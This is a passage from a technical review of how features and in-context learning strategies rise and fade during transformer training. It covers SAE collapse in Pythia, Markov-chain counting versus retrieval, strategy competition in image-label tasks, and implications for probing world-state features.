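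The most dramatic late drop in active features occurred in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 while the loss of the whole network kept falling. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer itself had changed: the effective number of directions in its activations fell from 84 to 28, and later to 13, and the remaining variation turned towards the directions that the output step reads. Training the SAE ten times longer increased its active features only from 37 to 38. The last layer tested in Pythia-410M showed no such collapse.

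The collapse resembles late fading on a large scale, but it doesn't show which information the layer lost. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing them with their average, so the SAE no longer described the layer accurately. The network still computed its predictions from those activations, so they must have contained the information it used. Refitting probes for particular features before and after the collapse could show what else survived.

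Nobody has applied any of these methods to a world-state feature across training. The language-model studies track features such as plural nouns, prepositions and repeated text. In a board-game model, a crosscoder would be most useful for finding an encoding that nobody had thought to label, such as the mine/yours encoding that researchers at first overlooked in Othello-GPT.

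## Did another strategy take over?

A feature can also fade because the network has learned a better way to predict its training data and no longer needs the computation that used the feature. Unlike a rotation of the feature's direction, this changes what the network does, at least on some inputs. Nobody has shown such a takeover for the state of a game board. The best-studied example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a rule from the prompt without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that this ability is often temporary. When transformers could predict their training data either from the context or from information stored in their weights, they first used the context and later relied on the weights, and their training loss fell throughout.

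### Inferring a table or recalling one

The case closest to world state involves Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A transition table lists these probabilities.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, generated sets of 4 to 2,048 random tables, each for 10 states, and trained a two-layer transformer on each set. Every training sequence was 512 states long and came from one table in the set. The network was given the states but not the table, so the table is a hidden fact behind the sequence, much like the board behind a list of Othello moves. Unlike the board, the table stays the same for the whole sequence.

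The network can infer the table by counting. If state $i$ has occurred $n_i$ times before, and state $j$ came next $m_{ij}$ times, a good estimate is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{m_{ij} + 1}{n_i + 10}$$

Alternatively, it can store the training tables in its weights and retrieve the ones that best explain the sequence:

$$P(j \mid i) = \sum_k w_k\, T^{(k)}_{ij}, \qquad w_k \propto p_k \prod_t T^{(k)}_{x_{t-1}x_t}$$

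Here $T^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th stored table, $p_k$ is how often it occurs in training, and $w_k$ is the probability that it produced the sequence $x$.

An invented example with two states, X and Y, shows why training favours retrieval. Each state repeats with a probability of 90% in table A and 20% in table B. Both tables are equally common, and the sequence so far is nine Xs followed by two Ys. Only one earlier step started from Y, so counting gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, for another Y. Retrieval uses all ten steps, which are about 95,000 times as likely under table A as under table B, so it predicts another Y with a probability of 90%. This is correct if the sequence came from table A.

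Now suppose a long sequence comes from a new chain, in which each state repeats 60% of the time. Counting gives an estimate that approaches 60%. Retrieval settles on table A, which fits slightly better than table B, and predicts 90%, which is less accurate than the plain average of the two tables, 55%. More context can therefore make retrieval worse on an unfamiliar chain, and Park and colleagues found the same with ten states.

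The training loss is measured only on familiar chains, so it can fall while predictions on new chains get worse. Retrieval also has a large advantage over counting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated that with 128 stored tables, ideal retrieval approaches its best performance after about 100 states. Ideal counting needs about 10,000 states to come close to that performance, far more than any training sequence contains.

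### How retrieval replaced counting

With 64 training chains, Park and colleagues' network first predicted states from their overall frequencies. Around step 600, it began to use transition counts, and its predictions improved sharply on both familiar and new chains. After about 1,000 steps, its predictions slowly got worse on new chains while they kept improving on familiar ones. This pattern occurred mostly with 32 to 1,024 training chains.

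The change was gradual, and for a long stretch of training the network's output was a blend of counting and retrieval. Park and colleagues described the network's predictions at each checkpoint as a weighted mixture of four ideal predictors, each using either counting or retrieval and either single states or transitions. They fitted the weights only on familiar chains, but the weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

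They also looked for stored tables in the second layer's MLP. For each neuron, they calculated which next states it would make more likely if it alone determined the output. They then took 100 rows from the transition tables and found the neuron that best matched each row. The table shows the average mismatch in trained networks, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. An untrained network scored 0.34.

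| Chains in training | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Park and colleagues report that neurons matching specific transitions appear in the retrieval phase but not in the counting phase. The evidence is clearest with four chains, where the network never goes through a lasting counting phase. With 64 chains, where counting appears and later disappears, the neurons matched familiar rows only slightly better than new ones. They suggest that a network with more tables to store spreads each transition over several neurons, which would make any single neuron a poor match.

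The attention patterns changed more clearly. In the counting phase, at step 855, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second layer attended to positions that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This two-step pattern, called an induction head, collects exactly the states that the counting formula uses. By step 110,133, the second layer attended almost evenly to the whole sequence. This fits retrieval, which uses evidence from every transition, but Park and colleagues left causal tests to later work.

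Gibson and colleagues ran such tests on the same task. They removed connections between parts of the network one at a time to find which ones mattered. In the retrieval phase, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a "task vector". The last MLP combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence into a chain A sequence, the network based its prediction on table B and the current state of the chain A sequence.

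Gibson and colleagues then trained linear decoders on the task vectors to test whether the vectors encode the transition counts or the identity of the chain. As benchmarks, they used vectors optimised to encode one or the other. Unless there were too many chains for the network's size, the task vectors contained more information about the chain's identity than the vectors optimised for counts did. They never contained more information about the counts than the vectors optimised for identity did. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the task vectors encode which stored chain is likely, not the transition statistics.

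If the task vector encodes the weights $w_k$ linearly, a linear probe can calculate the transition table from them, because the retrieved table is a weighted sum of the stored ones. A refitted probe tested on familiar chains could therefore score well throughout training, even after the network stopped inferring tables, and the fading would show up only on sequences from new chains.

### How many chains it takes

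The number of training chains determines whether counting appears and how long it lasts. Gibson and colleagues' networks learned to count transitions only when trained on more than about 94 chains. With fewer, they went straight from using single-state frequencies to retrieval. Near this threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either developed counting early or never did.

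Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a blend of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi = \theta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

If circuit $a$ currently predicts better, training raises $\theta$. This weakens the training signal to circuit $b$, whose gradient is multiplied by $1-\theta$. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if $b$ would have been better in the end. Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain raised the threshold tenfold.

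Above the threshold, counting wins at first but retrieval eventually replaces it, after a delay that grows with the number of chains $K$ roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(7000 - K)^{2}}$$

By this formula, the delay would be four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. With more than about 7,000 chains, counting should last indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit mainly to the residual stream and the last MLP, which lack the capacity to store and retrieve that many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since they can't rule out that a network would switch after even longer training.

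The thresholds also depend on the network's size. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains to develop counting, presumably because a larger network memorises tables faster.

### When two strategies share a circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a case in which two competing strategies also help each other. They trained a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two images with their labels, then a third image to label. One of the first two images always came from the same class as the third.

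The network can find the image that matches the third one and copy that image's label. This is in-context learning, and it works even with labels that the network has never seen on those characters. Or the network can remember from training which label belongs to the third image, find that label in the sequence and copy it. This second strategy still needs the sequence. When the correct label didn't appear there, the network was barely better than chance.

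Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two example images to see which strategy was dominant. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while the remembered-label strategy gives the original one. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The network mostly gave the swapped label at the start of this period and the original label at the end.

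The new strategy took over in the first layer. During in-context learning, this layer's heads copied information about each image to the label after it, so that the second layer could compare the third image with the earlier ones. Later, the first-layer heads at each label attended to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert a label into a typical image of its class, which would let the second layer make the same comparison as before, but they couldn't verify this directly.

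They showed that the second layer hardly changed. They replaced the second layer of each checkpoint from the whole run with the final network's second layer. After an initial flat phase, every checkpoint behaved almost exactly as it had with its own second layer. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state from one checkpoint, the network behaved as it had at that checkpoint, regardless of which checkpoint the second layer came from.

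This sharing helps in-context learning to emerge. On data with randomly assigned labels, where only in-context learning works, a new network was stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using remembered labels. That layer might have been left over from an earlier in-context phase, so they trained another network on data that only the remembered-label strategy could solve. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before then the layer was too unformed to help, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

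A fully developed remembered-label strategy has the opposite effect. When Singh and colleagues continued training late checkpoints of that network on the original data, in-context learning never appeared.

They reproduced the rise and fall with a toy model of four vectors, trained on the loss

$$L = \left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

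The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the first layer's role in in-context learning and in the remembered-label strategy, $b$ and $c$ for the shared second layer, and stars mark the target values. The symbol $\otimes$ combines vectors so that a strategy works only if all its parts are right. The model learns $a$ first because $a$ has 20 numbers and $d$ has 160. But because $\mu$ is positive, learning $a$ can't reduce the loss to zero, while learning $d$ can. As $d$ grows, the last term pushes $a$ back to zero.

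The toy model also predicts that in-context learning will last if it is no less accurate than its rival, which corresponds to $\mu = 0$. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching example identical to the image to be labelled, instead of another image of the same character. In-context learning then persisted until the end of training, and it also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer.

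The layer where a takeover happens seems to depend on the task. With Markov chains, the first layer attends to the previous state in both phases, while the second switches from selective to even attention. With labelled images, only the first layer switches. Circuits may not need to share much. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that the circuits for memorising and generalising were largely independent in their task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a temporary strategy even in a one-layer transformer that never develops induction heads.

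### Simple first, accurate later

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain why a network first learns something other than retrieval, even though retrieval fits the training data better. They argue that training trades simplicity for accuracy. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to predict a number $y$ from eight other numbers $x$. Within a sequence of 16 examples, $y$ was the same weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise. The weights, called a task, came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

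A network can estimate the weights from the examples alone by ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task:

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the earlier examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The model can also memorise the $M$ training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. This strategy is more accurate on the training tasks but less accurate on new ones.

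With very few tasks, the networks went straight to memorisation. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression and then towards the memorised tasks. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues borrow their explanation from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ training examples, the cost of a solution with loss $\ell$ and complexity $\lambda$ is approximately

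$$F = n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

and the solution with the lower cost is more probable. Suppose that memorisation has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a complexity 20 higher. After 1,000 examples, its better accuracy is worth 10 and its complexity costs 138, so ridge regression wins. After 100,000, the figures are 1,000 and 230, and memorisation wins. The balance tips at about 20,000 examples. If a larger set of tasks reduced the difference in loss to 0.001, it would tip at about 250,000.

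Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by estimating how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly from their trained values. As they had predicted, the complexity of memorising networks increased with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at around the point where ridge regression became temporary. But the estimate levelled off above 32 tasks, which they hadn't expected. The theory also implies that networks should always end up memorising, whereas those with 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. A limit on storage like the one Gibson and colleagues describe could explain why they never switched. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, so it applies to ordinary training only by analogy.

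*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a rival account in which no strategy takes over. It shows that the general solution is approximately the memorising one without its more complex terms. A network that learns the simple terms first would therefore pass close to the general solution on its way to memorising. This account fits the regression task, where Carroll and colleagues compared outputs but didn't trace circuits. It fits the Markov task less well, because the attention patterns show the network replacing one mechanism with another.

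Some of the earlier ability can remain in the network. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a three-block transformer on a similar regression task until it had lost much of its ability to handle new tasks. They then edited one MLP's weights to keep only the directions to which the network's output was most sensitive on average. This recovered roughly half of the lost performance on new tasks but made the network worse on memorised ones. The same edit to that block's attention layer only did harm. So part of what the network needed for new tasks was still in its weights, hidden by what the MLP had memorised.

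Features can likewise outlast the behaviour that depended on them. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) trained image classifiers on data with some labels replaced at random. As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their accuracy on new images peaked and then fell. Probes on the best hidden layers usually lost less accuracy than the networks themselves and levelled off at a higher accuracy. The result shows that a network can perform worse while its hidden layers still contain much of the information needed for the task, although image classes aren't world state.

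### Abilities that a small language model lost

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, looked for temporary abilities in an 11.5-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. Their "probes" are behavioural tests that score the model's predictions, not decoders trained on activations, so they can't show whether a feature was readable from its activations.

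Three of the eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five training runs.

| Test | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar used activation patching between the peak and final checkpoints of two further runs to find where the models lost the ability to end sentences. Patching had its main effect in the first three blocks, where it changed accuracy by 38.3 percentage points in one run and 23.3 in the other. The 23.3-point effect is statistically weak (z = 1.83, just below the usual threshold of 1.96). They also removed attention heads one by one and found a single critical head in each run, a different head each time but always in the first block.

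Removing one of these heads sometimes improved one ability and damaged another. Li and Sreedhar take this as evidence that the heads changed function during training rather than simply deteriorating. They don't identify the strategy that replaced the old one, and they present the result as a source of hypotheses.

The early peak may reflect knowledge of word frequencies more than understanding of sentences. A network that has learned little more than word frequencies will often predict full stops, so it could do well on a test that rewards them. Its score would then fall as it learned to choose between full stops and other continuations. Similarly, the Markov networks first predicted common states and only later used transitions. Comparing the peak scores with those of a predictor based only on word frequencies would test this explanation.

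### Unfamiliar inputs and patching

If a board feature only changes direction and later layers adjust to it, the network should still treat unfamiliar positions the same way, and moving the whole activation vector from one game to another should still have the same effect. If another strategy has taken over, at least one of these results should change.

The test inputs must be ones where the two strategies disagree. In Singh and colleagues' network, both strategies give the right label on ordinary sequences, and only the swapped labels separate them. Worse performance on unfamiliar inputs doesn't prove a takeover by itself. A network could also be fitting its training data more closely with the same mechanism, so the patching result matters too.

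In the Markov task, one patch could show whether a network counts or retrieves. Suppose a sequence from chain A ends in state 3, a sequence from chain B ends in state 7, and an experimenter replaces the second attention layer's output in A with its output from B. If the network counts, that output already describes what followed state 7, so the network should predict those states. If it retrieves, the output identifies chain B, so the network should predict what follows state 3 in chain B's transition table. Gibson and colleagues found the second result in networks that had memorised their chains, but they don't report the same patch for the counting phase.

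Memorised games can't explain Othello-GPT's legal moves, so if another strategy replaced the board feature, it would more plausibly be a set of shortcuts that work on typical boards. The model should then make more errors on unusual boards, and editing the board feature should have less effect. In AlphaZero, a new way of valuing material could likewise replace an earlier computation while the piece positions stayed readable.

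Studies of transient in-context learning have measured behaviour far more thoroughly than features. Carroll and colleagues compared outputs, and Singh and colleagues tracked behaviour, attention and the effect of swapping layers. Gibson and colleagues found that the task vector's information about the chain's identity grew during training, but they tested for transition counts only in trained networks that had already switched to retrieval. None of these studies refitted a probe for the transition table at every layer and checkpoint, using sequences from new chains. It is therefore unknown whether the inferred table becomes unreadable when retrieval takes over or stays readable but unused.
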